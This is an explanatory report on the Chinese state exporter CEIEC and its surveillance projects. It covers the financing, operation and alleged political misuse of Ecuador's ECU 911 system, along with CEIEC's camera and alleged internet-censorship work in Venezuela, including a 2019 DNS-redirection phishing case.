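# CEIEC and its exports of surveillance systems

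## CEIEC and how it sells security systems abroad

China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC) is a Chinese state-owned company that sells defence electronics and public-security systems to foreign governments and builds civil works for them. It dates from 1980 and is based in Beijing. Its best-known foreign project is ECU 911, Ecuador's national emergency-call and video-surveillance service, which it began building in 2011. It also supplied camera networks and other systems to Venezuela. The United States has sanctioned it more than once, most prominently over Venezuela in 2020 and over Cuba in November 2026.

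CEIEC belongs to China Electronics Corporation (CEC), a state-owned group that makes telecommunications equipment for civilian and military customers. CEIEC is older than CEC, which dates from 1989. It specialises in electronics and is one of only a handful of trading companies that China allows to sell its defence industry's products abroad. CEIEC has kept its name and remained state-owned since the 2020 sanctions. In November 2026, *U.S. Targets Chinese Firms for Supplying Military Gear to Cuban Army* (Castillo, 2026), a report on the Cuba measures, still described it as a state-owned exporter of defence electronics and security systems.

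Besides its defence work, CEIEC builds stadiums, power lines, water systems and broadcasting infrastructure, including a basketball arena in the Angolan city of Huambo during the country's post-war building boom. According to the law firm Steptoe, the US Treasury counted more than 200 CEIEC offices and subsidiaries worldwide, and the company calls itself a "close partner" of many foreign governments, militaries and security departments. By 2011, the year of the Ecuadorian contract, CEIEC had a defence electronics division and a separate international engineering division that had carried out projects in Africa and Asia, according to Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023). Their paper, *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*, is the most detailed study of how ECU 911 came about and draws on official documents and interviews with five current and former Ecuadorian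 officials.

### What a systems integrator does

In the security trade, CEIEC works mainly as a systems integrator, a contractor that combines cameras, networks, software and control rooms from many manufacturers into one system. An integrator has to make emergency calls, maps, video feeds and police radios work together at one operator's desk. Unlike a manufacturer that only delivers cameras, it is responsible to the customer if they don't work together.

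In Ecuador, for example, CEIEC handled integration and technical development, while a Chinese and an Ecuadorian firm shared the building works. Most of the components came from Chinese companies, but the data storage came from the American company Hewlett Packard. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer, supplied many of the roughly 4,300 cameras, according to *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* by AidData, a research laboratory at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, that tracks Chinese state lending project by project. AidData also lists later purchases of Huawei equipment by Ecuador, which were small compared with the $240 million project: about $700,000 in 2014, and $900,000 over 2015 and 2016 for a mobile rapid-response system. A July 2020 U.S. Senate staff report, written for the Democratic minority on the Foreign Relations Committee,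 named Huawei and CEIEC together as the system's main builders. That description is accurate but leaves out the difference between CEIEC's role as integrator and Huawei's as equipment supplier.

The most important thing CEIEC made itself was the software platform that connects the components and coordinates each centre. Officials told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that the company handed over the source code, so in principle Ecuador could have developed the software on its own, but it never did. When ECU 911 wanted a change, CEIEC's technicians made it under the supervision of their Ecuadorian counterparts, and CEIEC handled repairs until December 2018. The researchers conclude that little or no technical knowledge passed to Ecuador beyond how to operate the system.

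The integrator's commercial hold on a customer grows after the sale. From January 2019 Ecuador stopped renewing CEIEC's technical support. Officials thought the price unreasonable and believed the company had raised it arbitrarily. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane take this as a sign that CEIEC tried to profit from Ecuador's dependence on its software. The evidence is one-sided, since it comes from an ECU 911 official on the buyer's side of the price dispute. The same official's account of the alternative is harder to dismiss. Upgrading without CEIEC would mean replacing all the equipment with other firms' products, which is technically possible but, in the researchers' judgement, extremely expensive.

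### How Ecuador came to buy

The sale began while Ecuador had few lenders. Its default on $3.2 billion of bonds had cut it off from the international credit markets, and Americas Quarterly counted $6.68 billion in Chinese finance in the first few years afterwards. Some of that money was tied to a specific builder. In June 2010, for example, the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank) agreed to lend $1.68 billion for a hydropower plant that Sinohydro, a Chinese state company, would build. In February 2011, the oil company PetroChina released $1 billion in exchange for future deliveries of oil. The ECU 911 deal would combine these two arrangements.

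Ecuadorian officials first saw the Chinese technology in 2008, when they toured the security system that Beijing had set up for the Olympic Games. They expressed interest, and China then offered to finance a similar project adapted to Ecuador's requirements, on condition that CEIEC carry it out. This is a tied loan, which the borrower must spend with suppliers from the lender's country. In January 2011 an Ecuadorian technical commission went to Beijing to settle the terms, and soon afterwards Vice-Admiral Homero Arellano, the coordinating minister of security, signed an agreement with CEIEC.

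According to AidData, the first phase was completed in early December 2011 and a second-phase contract was signed on 23 December. President Rafael Correa opened the first national centre, in Samborondón near Guayaquil, on 6 February 2012.

Accounts differ on how open the choice of CEIEC was. *Made in China, Exported to the World*, an April 2019 New York Times article by Paul Mozur, Jonah Kessel and Melissa Chan, is the best-known critical account. It reported that Ecuador held no public tender and that the parties negotiated the terms through Chinese military attachés. The officials whom Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane interviewed described a longer and more deliberate process. They said the government set up a technical commission in 2008, with members from the security ministry and the navy, to study systems in Argentina, Brazil, China, England, Spain and the United States. They said Ecuador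 then copied British practice for video surveillance and American practice for the 911 emergency line, and one former director compared the result to a made-to-measure suit.

Both accounts come from witnesses with a stake in the matter. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane object that the Times reporters did their work during the presidency of Lenín Moreno, who had fallen out with Correa, and consulted nobody connected with Correa's government. Their own interviewees include two former directors of ECU 911 and a former deputy defence minister, who have good reason to remember the process as careful.

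Still, the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The officials' testimony covers how a study commission decided what the government wanted, but it describes no rival bid of the kind a tender would use to settle the supplier and price. A rival bid could have achieved little anyway, because the Chinese offer of finance required CEIEC as the builder, according to Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane's own research. They object to the Times article's sources, its neglect of Ecuadorian motives and its claims about surveillance, but they do not contest the absence of a tender. It seems most likely, then, that Ecuadorians had a real part in the design and that the loan determined the supplier. The only source for the role of the military attachés is the Times reporters' account.

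Other critics see the deal as part of a wider pattern. *The Weight of China in Ecuador*, published in the US military's magazine Diálogo Américas, describes an investigation by the Ecuadorian journalists' organisation Fundación Mil Hojas. The investigation found that many of the Chinese loans made under Correa were confidential, involved no public bidding and required Ecuador to hire Chinese companies. Autonomia Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) argues that debt, infrastructure and political alignment came as one package, which left Ecuador little room to diversify its suppliers or obtain independent audits of what it had bought.

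In *The Chinese Surveillance State in Latin America?*, a companion study of projects in Argentina and Ecuador, Vila Seoane and Álvarez Velasco argue instead that governments buy Chinese surveillance technology because it costs less, whatever their political sympathies. That may well be true of the trade in general, but it is hard to test on ECU 911 because there is no competing bid to compare with CEIEC's price. The main complaint inside Ecuador was that the government had paid too much, though this remains an allegation. César Navas, then a minister and previously the system's director, denied in January 2018 that the state auditor had any report against him. Perhaps CEIEC's decisive advantage was the credit available from the bank backing it, rather than its price.

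### The loan

That bank was China Development Bank, one of the state banks Beijing uses to finance projects abroad. AidData puts its loan for ECU 911 at $240 million over eight years, at a fixed interest rate of 7.159%, with a two-year grace period on principal. Ecuador secured the loan with oil. Its state oil company, Petroecuador, agreed to sell crude or fuel oil to PetroChina at a price tied to the American benchmark, West Texas Intermediate. PetroChina paid for the oil into an account that Petroecuador held with China Development Bank in China. Petroecuador had to keep a balance there of at least 130% of the principal and interest due each quarter.

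As a result, a Chinese company had deposited the money for each payment with the lender before the payment was due. This helps explain why a bank would lend to a government that had so recently defaulted.

AidData infers these terms rather than taking them from a separate ECU 911 loan agreement. On 27 June 2011 Ecuador signed a facility with China Development Bank worth about $2.05 billion. AidData divides it into a discretionary part of $1.4 billion (Tranche A) and an oil-related part of 4 billion yuan, then about $652 million. It judges that the ECU 911 money probably came out of Tranche A and applies that tranche's terms to the project. The inference is reasonable, since the dates fit. It means that the oil contract, for at least 72,000 barrels a day, secured the whole facility and not just ECU 911, which accounted for less than an eighth of it. Summaries of the deal tend to omit this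 distinction.

To illustrate the scale, suppose Ecuador drew the full $240 million at the start, paid only interest for two years, and then repaid the principal in 24 equal quarterly instalments over the remaining six years. The actual schedule may have differed.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the first year | $240 million × 7.159% | about $17 million |
| Principal in each quarterly payment | $240 million ÷ 24 | $10 million |
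| First quarterly payment after the grace period | $10 million + $4.3 million interest | about $14 million |
| Cash reserve to match that payment | 130% of the payment | about $19 million |

The payments and the reserve would both shrink as the debt fell. Interest over the eight years would total about $88 million, more than a third of the amount borrowed.

The Senate staff report cites Ecuador's loans-for-oil deals with China as an example of predatory lending. The loans certainly carried a commercial interest rate and were not aid. Whether they were predatory depends on what other loans Ecuador could have obtained, and after its default it could get nothing comparable on the bond market. Some later Chinese support was free. In 2015 the Chinese embassy agreed to donate goods worth $15.4 million to ECU 911, and in 2016 China gave $10 million for a laboratory at ECU 911's Quito headquarters.

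### Bolivia and Angola

ECU 911 became CEIEC's showpiece. *Chinese technology improves Ecuador’s emergency-reaction capability*, an article by Li and Wang in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, said the system's performance had brought in security contracts from Venezuela and Bolivia, and that Peru and Argentina were interested. The newspaper had reason to promote a Chinese success, but Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane also found that CEIEC used the Ecuadorian case to pitch similar projects around the region.

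Bolivia's version, BOL-110, also put police and emergency services under one command system, but its loan had much easier terms than Ecuador's. In December 2016, China Eximbank lent Bolivia 350 million yuan for the first phase at 2% interest over 15 years, with CEIEC as the contractor, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 350 million government concessional loan for Phase I*. AidData puts the "grant element", the share of a loan that amounts to a gift because of its easy terms, at about 10% for ECU 911 and about 48% for BOL-110, though the Bolivian figure assumes a five-year grace period that AidData took from the second phase. Bolivia ratified the loan through a public law in January 2017 and still owed about $42 million on it at the end of 2023.

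The money paid for a command centre in the Miraflores district of La Paz, with 32 consoles to monitor 620 cameras in La Paz and neighbouring El Alto. President Evo Morales opened the first phase in August 2019. He gave a lower count of 550 cameras and also listed 100 patrol vehicles, the Bolivian newspaper El País reported in *Inauguran nuevo sistema para combatir inseguridad* (2019). Morales told the police that Bolivia was using artificial intelligence to fight crime. The wider plan included five drones, as well as location trackers and emergency buttons for 2,000 public transport vehicles.

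A second loan of 350 million yuan, on the same terms, followed in June 2018. It was meant to fund the system's extension to control centres in six cities, including Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Trinidad and Oruro, again with CEIEC as contractor. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 350 million government concessional loan for BOL-110* gives 20 August 2019 as the completion date for this phase too. That date is doubtful because it is the same as for the first phase, which Morales was only then opening, and because Bolivia had drawn only about $30 million, or roughly three-fifths, of the second loan by the end of 2019.

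Much less is publicly known about Angola's system. TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019) cites a New York Times report that Angola, Venezuela and Bolivia were among the countries that had bought replicas of the Ecuadorian network. The Angolan government already knew CEIEC, which had worked in the country as a builder for years. But the newspaper's report is weaker evidence than Bolivia's loan agreements, and it does not establish what the Angolan system cost, who financed it or how closely it resembles the original.

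## ECU 911 in Ecuador: how it works, who watched and what it achieved

ECU 911 is first of all an emergency telephone service. Ecuador used to have several emergency numbers, which the government blamed in its 2011 security plan for patchy responses and public confusion. The new service put the police, fire brigades, Red Cross, health ministry, transit agency and armed forces behind one number, 911. By 2016 it had 16 centres (two national, five zonal and nine local), according to Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane. They took about 62 million calls between 2012 and 2016, about 10 million of them emergencies that needed a response.

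### From a call to a patrol car

An operator who takes a call has to find out what happened, where, and which services are needed. CEIEC's software combines police services, video, satellite positioning, maps and an analysis of the available resources, according to PML Daily's *Chinese tech supports Ecuador's response to COVID-19* (2020). The operator can place the incident on a map, check whether a camera covers it and find a vehicle to send. Taxi drivers can also alert the police without calling, by pressing a red button that sends their location and video from the car, Li and Wang reported.

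The street cameras feed the same centres. Operators steer them with joysticks and zoom in when something looks wrong. New York Times reporters who visited Quito in 2019 found 30 police officers on duty for 800 cameras, or about 27 cameras each. Nobody sees most of the footage live, so a camera is more useful once a caller has told the operator where to look. Lidia Rueda, a community organiser in a dangerous part of Quito, told the reporters that police rarely responded to crimes committed in front of cameras and that her own neighbourhood had no cameras.

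Camera counts vary with the date and the source. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane give about 4,600 for 2016, rising later to about 6,400. The Times reporters gave about 4,300 in April 2019. Six months later, Schifrin and Sagalyn's report for the American broadcaster PBS, *Is this Chinese technology a Trojan horse for spreading authoritarianism*, gave 4,600. Autonomia Digital gives more than 6,600 by 2021. The apparent dip in 2019 probably comes from different ways of counting, such as whether to include broken cameras. All of these counts are far higher than the 136 cameras Quito had in 2008 and the 205 Guayaquil had in 2005, before the network was built.

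CEIEC installed more equipment, including video surveillance systems and large data stores, in the laboratory that China paid for in 2016. According to AidData's *Chinese Government provides $10 million grant for ECU 911 Project*, the laboratory was built in the six weeks before President Xi Jinping opened it on a state visit on 18 November 2016. Wang Fei, CEIEC's manager in Ecuador, said ten Chinese technicians worked there, and their help continued until at least 2019.

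The emergency service has a good reputation, including outside China. The European Emergency Number Association certified it. According to Li and Wang, CEIEC's staff restored communications at the Quito centre within about 40 minutes after the earthquake of April 2016. Their figures for everyday response times are harder to accept. They wrote that more than half of police officers now reached the scene within ten minutes, and that this had once taken more than two and a half hours. They gave no source for the earlier figure, which would have been hard to measure when the country had several unconnected emergency numbers.

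### Phones and faces

The Times reporters wrote that the system let the authorities track phones and might later get facial recognition. The U.S. Senate staff report repeats both points from the newspaper, so it does not confirm them independently. An emergency service has an ordinary reason to locate phones, since callers often don't know where they are, but the same function would be useful for spying.

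Anaís Córdova, who worked as a researcher on a study of surveillance in Latin America by the digital-rights group Access Now, believes the authorities did use it that way. Interviewed for *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (Flores, 2022), Córdova said the authorities had used cameras and phone sensors to locate environmental activists, especially people close to the campaign against oil drilling in the Yasuní forest. Córdova referred to news reports but gave no document or individual case, so the capability is better established than its use against activists.

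In July 2019 Quito's mayor, Jorge Yunda, announced a scheme that would have made the capital the first Ecuadorian city to use facial recognition, according to Primicias' *Cinco barrios estratégicos de Quito tendrán videovigilancia con reconocimiento facial*. The city bought 119 suitable cameras and connected them to ECU 911. But Primicias' *Quito instaló 119 cámaras de reconocimiento facial inservibles* reported that officers used them only for ordinary monitoring, even though they had recognition software from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision on eight computers.

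Other cities also bought such cameras. *Informe sobre la vulneración de los derechos ciudadanos* (Thiel, 2022), which the press-freedom group Fundamedios submitted to the United Nations, counted 353 of them in Quito, Guayaquil, Cuenca and Latacunga by October 2021. The four cities had paid almost $3 million for them, separately from CEIEC's original contract. None of the cameras recognised faces, because the cities had not connected them to a database with the right software.

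ECU 911 itself was then planning to buy 1,294 cameras. Its officials told Fundamedios that the police would acquire the software to match faces against records of Ecuadorians and foreign residents. Global Voices, an international network of writers, noticed that officials denied using facial recognition when they answered requests for information, but spoke of using it at public events. The gap between buying the cameras and getting them to match faces may explain this contradiction.

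### The feed at the intelligence agency

The most important part of the April 2019 investigation by Mozur, Kessel and Chan was what the reporters saw at the National Intelligence Secretariat (Senain), the domestic intelligence agency that President Correa created in 2009. They went to an unmarked bunker outside Quito to interview its head, Jorge Costa. Staff allowed them to film only a single view, according to a transcript of the newspaper's companion video on VoiceTube, a language-learning site. During a break, the reporters saw live feeds from ECU 911 through a window behind the interview area. The window had been frosted until a reporter turned what looked like a dimmer switch, according to The Verge's *The NYT investigates China's surveillance-state exports*. When the reporters pointed out the feeds, officials admitted that the agency could access the public cameras.

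Ecuador Times reported in *Espionage to detractors of the correismo was forged from the Ecu 911* (2019) that Costa had confirmed Senain had a "mirror version" of the police system. This is strong evidence that Senain had access, because it combines direct observation with an admission against the agency's interest. An intelligence official later told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane the same thing. The official said that the footage held no strategic information, that the agency rarely used it, and that the agency relied on IBM's Watson software for its daily analysis.

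The evidence about particular victims is much weaker. The best-known case is that of Mario Pazmiño, a retired colonel and former intelligence chief who publicly criticised Correa. In 2013 a camera went up near his home in a safe part of Quito, pointing at the second floor where he lived. Pazmiño said that government agents had followed him until the camera system arrived. The location is odd, given that some of the city's most dangerous districts had no cameras. Ricardo Camacho, a security analyst, told the Ecuadorian press that it was "not unreasonable" to suspect espionage through ECU 911, since the technology was suitable. But the reporters produced no log, order or recording to show that anyone at Senain watched Pazmiño through the camera.

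Senain's record strengthens the suspicion. The agency compiled confidential reports on the opposition legislator Cléver Jiménez and the journalist Fernando Villavicencio between December 2013 and April 2014, according to Periodismo de Investigación (2021). In 2015 leaked files showed that Ecuador had hired Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware for phones and computers. Correa called the affair a "political show", and the attorney general never opened an investigation, according to Global Voices. However, these cases concern surveillance by means other than street cameras, and spyware on a critic's phone would reveal far more than such cameras could.

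Because Quito had too few officers, the Senate staff concluded that the system was probably better suited to spying on individuals than to fighting crime. This is a fair point about capacity, since a few people can follow one target but cannot guard a city. But the shortage is little evidence of how often anyone used the system to spy on individuals.

President Moreno responded within days. He said that Correa's government had made "perverse" use of the system by spying on political opponents, and that his own government had stopped this. His interior minister, María Paula Romo, said that the authorities used the information only for security. These assurances are hard to reconcile with what the reporters saw. Moreno had himself appointed Costa, according to El Telégrafo's *Moreno*, and the agency was still receiving the feeds. Moreno had ordered Senain's closure in 2018, but according to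 LatinNews' *Ecuador terminates then resuscitates intelligence agency*, it survived "in all but name" as the Centre for Strategic Intelligence.

ECU 911's director at the time, Francisco Robayo, denied that the system was for spying on or intimidating opponents. Huawei disclaimed responsibility for how governments used its technology, according to *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador* (SilvanoHdz, 2019), a summary of the investigation published by a Mexican university institute. A Huawei executive, Edwin Diender, gave PBS a similar answer about such systems in general, but admitted he was personally concerned that some governments might use them against their critics.

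### Did crime fall?

Ecuador's government promoted ECU 911 as a way to reduce crime, and its supporters offer several figures. Li and Wang, writing after the 2016 earthquake, cited the security ministry and the national statistics institute and said that crime had fallen by 24% since the system came into service. AidData cites the same institute for a fall of 11.8% by January 2018. Robayo claimed a 13% fall across a range of offences during 2017 and 2018.

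These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 24% and the 11.8% measured the same thing from the same starting point, crime would have risen by about 16% between the two dates, while the network covered the whole country. More likely, they cover different offences or periods. All three claims lack a definition of the crimes counted, so it is impossible to tell which is most accurate.

Even an agreed figure would not isolate the effect of ECU 911, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the same years. Ecuador's homicide rate had been falling since 2009, three years before the first national centre opened, and Autonomia Digital cites police reforms and social programmes as other causes. A single emergency number can also make the system look less effective, because people report more crimes when reporting is easier.

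Because the centres opened at different times, a better test would compare crime in places that already had one with crime in similar places that did not yet have one. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane leave the question of deterrence to future research. Córdova argues that no evidence links more cameras to less crime. That is a fair criticism of the official claims, but it does not show that the cameras had no effect.

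Later homicide figures show how unreliable before-and-after comparisons are. Official counts put Ecuador's homicide rate at about 6 per 100,000 people in 2017 and about 45 in 2023. It fell to just under 40 in 2024, then rose again in 2025. If ECU 911 is credited with the earlier fall, the same reasoning would make it responsible for the sevenfold rise. The growth of organised crime explains the rise much better. According to Autonomia Digital, cameras in public places were of little use against gangs that had encrypted communications, ran their own surveillance and controlled territory.

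### A Chinese model or an Ecuadorian one?

Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane argue that Ecuadorian officials adapted foreign technology to a local idea, "integral security", which covered disasters, health and accidents as well as crime. They reject the view that Ecuador imported an authoritarian model of surveillance. Ecuadorians have always managed and operated the system. A small group of technicians trained in China and then taught their colleagues. Britain's College of Policing also sent specialists in 2014 to train operators in video surveillance. Local agencies wrote the operating rules together, including a chain of custody for video and confidentiality for emergency calls. The buildings were also designed as Ecuadorians wanted, with public parks around them so that they would not look like closed security compounds.

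The British training came from a documented agreement with a democratic government, and it is difficult to reconcile with the claim that Ecuador simply copied Chinese methods. The handover of the source code is weaker evidence, since Ecuadorians never modified the code. Ecuador adapted the institutions around the software much more than the software itself.

The researchers also cite transparency, because ECU 911 has put administrative documents on its website since 2014. It still publishes such material, including its *Informe preliminar rendicion de cuentas planta central 2024* (2025), which covers surveillance points, ambulances and spending. But Thiel found that in 2013 Homero Arellano, the minister who had signed the agreement with CEIEC, classified the protocols for emergency calls and video surveillance until 2028. The public therefore cannot read the rules for surveillance or check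 the safeguards that the researchers' interviewees praised.

The study's main limit is that all five interviewees were officials. The researchers spoke to neither CEIEC nor anyone who says the state watched them, which is the opposite of the gap they criticise in the Times article. The intelligence officials who told them they had not used ECU 911 to watch citizens were the people with the strongest reason to deny it.

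Still, their main finding and the newspaper's can both be true. Ecuadorians could design the rules, run the centres and answer emergencies well while Senain, an Ecuadorian intelligence agency, received a copy of the video. Such spying would not need direction from Beijing. Officials in Ecuador bear more responsibility for Senain's access if the country had more control over the system.

The main disagreement is over where the idea for that access came from. Pazmiño told PBS that Ecuador chose Chinese companies because China had already developed a way to monitor its population. The newspaper's video likewise presented political control as the purpose of the design. Neither account establishes who asked for the feed to Senain, or whether CEIEC proposed it, so the claim that China exported its political model along with its equipment remains an inference. Calling the whole criticism "unfounded"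 goes too far, though, because the part about access is well supported.

### Repairs, sanctions and new rules

The system began to deteriorate before CEIEC left. Moreno's government cut security spending from 2017, which delayed upgrades, and CEIEC's technical support ended in December 2018 after the dispute over its price. On 28 May 2021 the legislator Pamela Aguirre said that 17% of the cameras, about 1,000, were past their useful life. Autonomia Digital reports that 17% no longer worked from 2022, when the servers were also nearing their storage limits. These are different claims, since an old camera may still work, but both may come from one estimate whose meaning changed as people repeated it.

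Autonomia Digital says that US sanctions complicated repairs. The United States sanctioned CEIEC over Venezuela on 30 November 2020, almost two years after the support ended and later than both the price dispute and the budget cuts, so the sanctions cannot have been the original cause. But they may well have made the problem harder to solve. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane found that Ecuador's use of the US dollar made talks on a new contract with CEIEC more difficult.

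The break with CEIEC may also have been only partial. Thiel found in 2021 that ECU 911 had kept the terms that let it buy maintenance from the Chinese supplier without a public tender, even though the contract had expired. Neither Moreno nor his successor, Guillermo Lasso, tried to shut the system down. Officials used it during the pandemic, the vaccination campaign and the reopening of beaches. A senior ECU 911 official also listed the protests of October 2019 among the times it had been essential, which suggests that emergency coordination and crowd monitoring can overlap closely.

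A 2024 decree put municipal cameras under ECU 911. This matters for facial recognition because cities had bought the 353 cameras capable of it. In July 2025 the service also issued rules for connecting its platform with the systems of Penipe, a small municipality. The resolution appears in the official gazette held by Ecuador's constitutional court (Corte Constitucional, 2025).

Ecuador had no general data-protection law until 2021, long after the cameras were installed, and Thiel found that even this law did not deal specifically with video surveillance. In January 2026 the data-protection authority advised that visible signs were a valid way for public bodies to tell people about cameras (EY, *Absolución de consulta planteada a la Superintendencia de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026), although a sign does not show passers-by which agencies receive the video.

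A 2026 resolution also requires impact assessments, strict limits on how long agencies keep data, and human oversight of algorithmic decisions, according to Autonomia Digital. ECU 911 will have to apply these rules to software that it has never modified without CEIEC.

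## CEIEC's work in Venezuela: cameras and internet controls

Venezuela was a CEIEC customer years before Ecuador was. According to Global Voices, it bought radar and command posts from the company in 2005 and 2014 under defence-cooperation agreements. That account is the only source for both purchases and gives no quantities or prices, but they look like ordinary arms sales. CEIEC became controversial in Venezuela for its work on street cameras, prison surveillance and, according to the US government, internet censorship.

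### The 30,000-camera plan

In August 2013 the interior minister, Miguel Rodríguez Torres, announced that Venezuela would install 30,000 surveillance cameras from CEIEC. Seed Daily reported that the country had recorded 16,000 murders the year before. The network, known as SIMA (Integrated Monitoring and Assistance System), was to cover 16 cities and cost about $1.06 billion, according to Diario La Voz. That was more than four times the price of ECU 911, CEIEC's earlier model, for about seven times as many cameras. The plan also included national, regional and municipal command centres with their own telecommunications links.

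Global Voices rounds the price to $1 billion. Azpúrua and Puyosa (2026), in *Watch the Watchers*, the most detailed study of state surveillance in Venezuela, put it at $1.2 billion. The minister's figure is probably the best guide to the original plan. How much Venezuela paid is less clear, because it may not have spent the amount announced. A columnist at Caracas Chronicles' *Boondoggle Chronicles* (2013) joked that officials had negotiated their commission in a back room without cameras, but offered no evidence of a bribe.

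The project started in Petare, a district of eastern Caracas with a high crime rate. Azpúrua and Puyosa confirm that the pilot began operating in 2013, and a Reuters photographer took pictures of the monitors at SIMA's Caracas headquarters that December, so CEIEC delivered at least part of the system. But according to Global Voices, the government never carried out the agreement in full, which was one reason the project failed to reduce crime.

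Later official counts suggest that the network fell far short of the plan. In June 2025 the commander of VEN911, the national emergency and camera service that developed alongside SIMA, reported 26 control centres and 3,920 working cameras, 13% of the number planned twelve years earlier. By December the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, put the total at about 7,000 cameras, still less than a quarter of the planned number. These figures don't measure how many cameras CEIEC delivered, since some of its cameras may have broken down and many of the newer ones came from two other Chinese manufacturers, Hikvision and Dahua.

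It is also hard to tell how much of VEN911 is CEIEC's work. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that CEIEC restructured the whole system, including its video surveillance, emergency dispatch and data analysis. Elsewhere they attribute VEN911's infrastructure to ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, but say the extent of ZTE's role is unclear. CEIEC's most recognisable equipment is a mobile command unit that raises several cameras on a telescopic mast.

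The evidence of political use is stronger for Venezuela than for Ecuador, because a minister admitted it. In July 2025 Cabello said on his television programme that street cameras had been key to identifying people who protested after the disputed presidential election of July 2024. "Now there are cameras everywhere, so behave yourselves," he added. A report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) also describes the use of the 911 network against dissidents, but its account relies largely on Azpúrua and Puyosa.

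Cabello did not specify which cameras the police had used, so the admission is stronger evidence against the camera network as a whole than against any one supplier. The clearest case of advanced analysis comes from Los Teques, near Caracas, where the mayor showed off a control room whose Hikvision software could recognise faces and number plates.

In 2016 CEIEC supplied a surveillance system called Sitesep for Venezuela's prisons. According to Global Voices, its stated aims were "security, order, discipline, and human rights". Azpúrua and Puyosa also list the project among CEIEC's work, but neither source says which prisons received equipment, what the system cost or whether it worked.

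### What the US Treasury alleges

The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced sanctions on CEIEC in November 2020 in a press release, *Treasury Sanctions CEIEC for Supporting the Illegitimate Maduro Regime’s Efforts*. It said that CEIEC had supported President Nicolás Maduro's "malicious cyber efforts" since 2017. According to the Treasury, CEIEC had given government bodies software, training and technical expertise, which they used against Venezuelans. The Treasury said the company had also provided cyber support and technical experts to CANTV, the state telephone company, which it said controlled 70% of the country's internet service. It called CEIEC's software and hardware "a commercialized version" of the Great Firewall, China's national system for blocking and filtering internet traffic.

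The Treasury listed several abuses by CANTV, which often blocked independent newspapers and streams of opposition speeches. In February 2019 CANTV redirected visitors from an opposition website to a fake copy, and it restricted social media on 5 January 2020, the day of a leadership vote in the National Assembly. The Treasury did not explain what CEIEC contributed to any of these episodes. It named no product, contract or delivery date and published no technical evidence.

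The list also includes the power failures and weak or lost phone signals that Venezuelans experienced on 30 April 2019, during an uprising against Maduro. These may have kept people from the news, but they are not evidence of filtering. A power failure can switch off home routers and phone masts, while a filter works only on a running network.

### How a provider blocks a website

To open a website, a browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that matches names to addresses. Internet providers normally run DNS servers for their customers, so a provider can block a site by returning a false address or none at all. This takes little work, since the provider only has to change its own directory. Users can get around the block by switching to a public DNS server, such as Google's or Cloudflare's.

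To stop those users as well, a provider needs equipment that inspects traffic. If a web page is unencrypted, the equipment can read the request and cut it off. Encryption hides the page, but the browser usually still sends the site's name in readable form at the start of the connection. A server that hosts many sites uses this field, called Server Name Indication (SNI), to identify which one the visitor wants. The equipment can read the name and break the connection before the page loads. A provider can also block all traffic to a server's numerical address, though this may cut off other sites on the same server.

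CANTV could falsify its own directory without outside help, but inspecting traffic across a national network takes specialised equipment of the kind the Treasury accuses CEIEC of supplying.

Researchers detect blocks by trying to open the same sites from different networks and recording where each attempt fails. The Venezuelan monitoring group VE sin Filtro, part of an organisation that Azpúrua directs, keeps a public index of the results. VE sin Filtro's *Bloqueos de internet en Venezuela* counts a failure as a block only if it is technically measurable, persists over time and at different points of access, and has no other explanation, such as a fault. Many of the measurements come from OONI Probe, a testing app from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI).

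In early 2019, as the opposition leader Juan Guaidó challenged Maduro's claim to the presidency, OONI measured blocks on Wikipedia and then on Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. OONI reported in *New report* that CANTV had added SNI filtering to its DNS blocking. Its researchers checked the automated results with manual tests, so a chance fault is an unlikely explanation.

The controls later tightened. X (formerly Twitter) has been inaccessible on the main providers since August 2024, when Maduro ordered its suspension. In January 2025 VE sin Filtro reported three consecutive days of blocks on public DNS servers, according to the Internet Society's *Service blocking*. Those blocks cut off the easiest way to get around falsified DNS records. VE sin Filtro's *Censored Network* describes further blocks around the 2025 regional and municipal elections, including on sites that covered the vote.

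### The fake volunteer site of February 2019

In February 2019 Guaidó asked Venezuelans to sign up online to help distribute humanitarian aid. The form at voluntariosxvenezuela.com asked for their name, identity number, phone number and home location, and whether they had a car or a medical degree, according to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. If the government obtained the answers, it would have a list of opposition supporters.

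VE sin Filtro (2019) found that somebody copied the site on 11 February with a standard downloading tool, which left a timestamp in the page's code. The copy went up at voluntariovenezuela.com, which lacks the "s" and "x" in the real address. The report also found that from about 10:30 the next morning, when customers looked up the real site, CANTV gave them the fake site's address. That day Guaidó was urging crowds at a large march to register.

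The group's tests show that CANTV used DNS injection, in which something on the network reads customers' lookups and forges the replies. The researchers first looked up the real site through CANTV's own DNS server and received the false address, which altered records on that server could explain. But they received the same false address when they sent the lookup to Google's and Cloudflare's servers. When they sent it to an internet address with no DNS server, an answer still came back, so something on CANTV's network must have been forging the replies.

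Visitors on an unencrypted connection reached the copy with no warning except a changed web address. Those on an encrypted connection saw a security alert, because the fake site could not present a valid certificate for the real site's domain name. The redirection stopped early on 13 February, but returned for about an hour the next day and again on 21 February, when the attackers used a different address and hosting company.

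VE sin Filtro estimated that tens of thousands of people had given their details to the fake site, a figure it considered conservative. It based this on the size of Guaidó's campaign and CANTV's share of traffic, not on a count of submitted forms. Vice reported that there was too little data to judge, and that the attackers might have reached hundreds of people. Pro-government accounts published victims' personal data, according to DFRLab's *Venezuelan Pro-Regime Accounts Publish Personal Data of Phishing Victims*.

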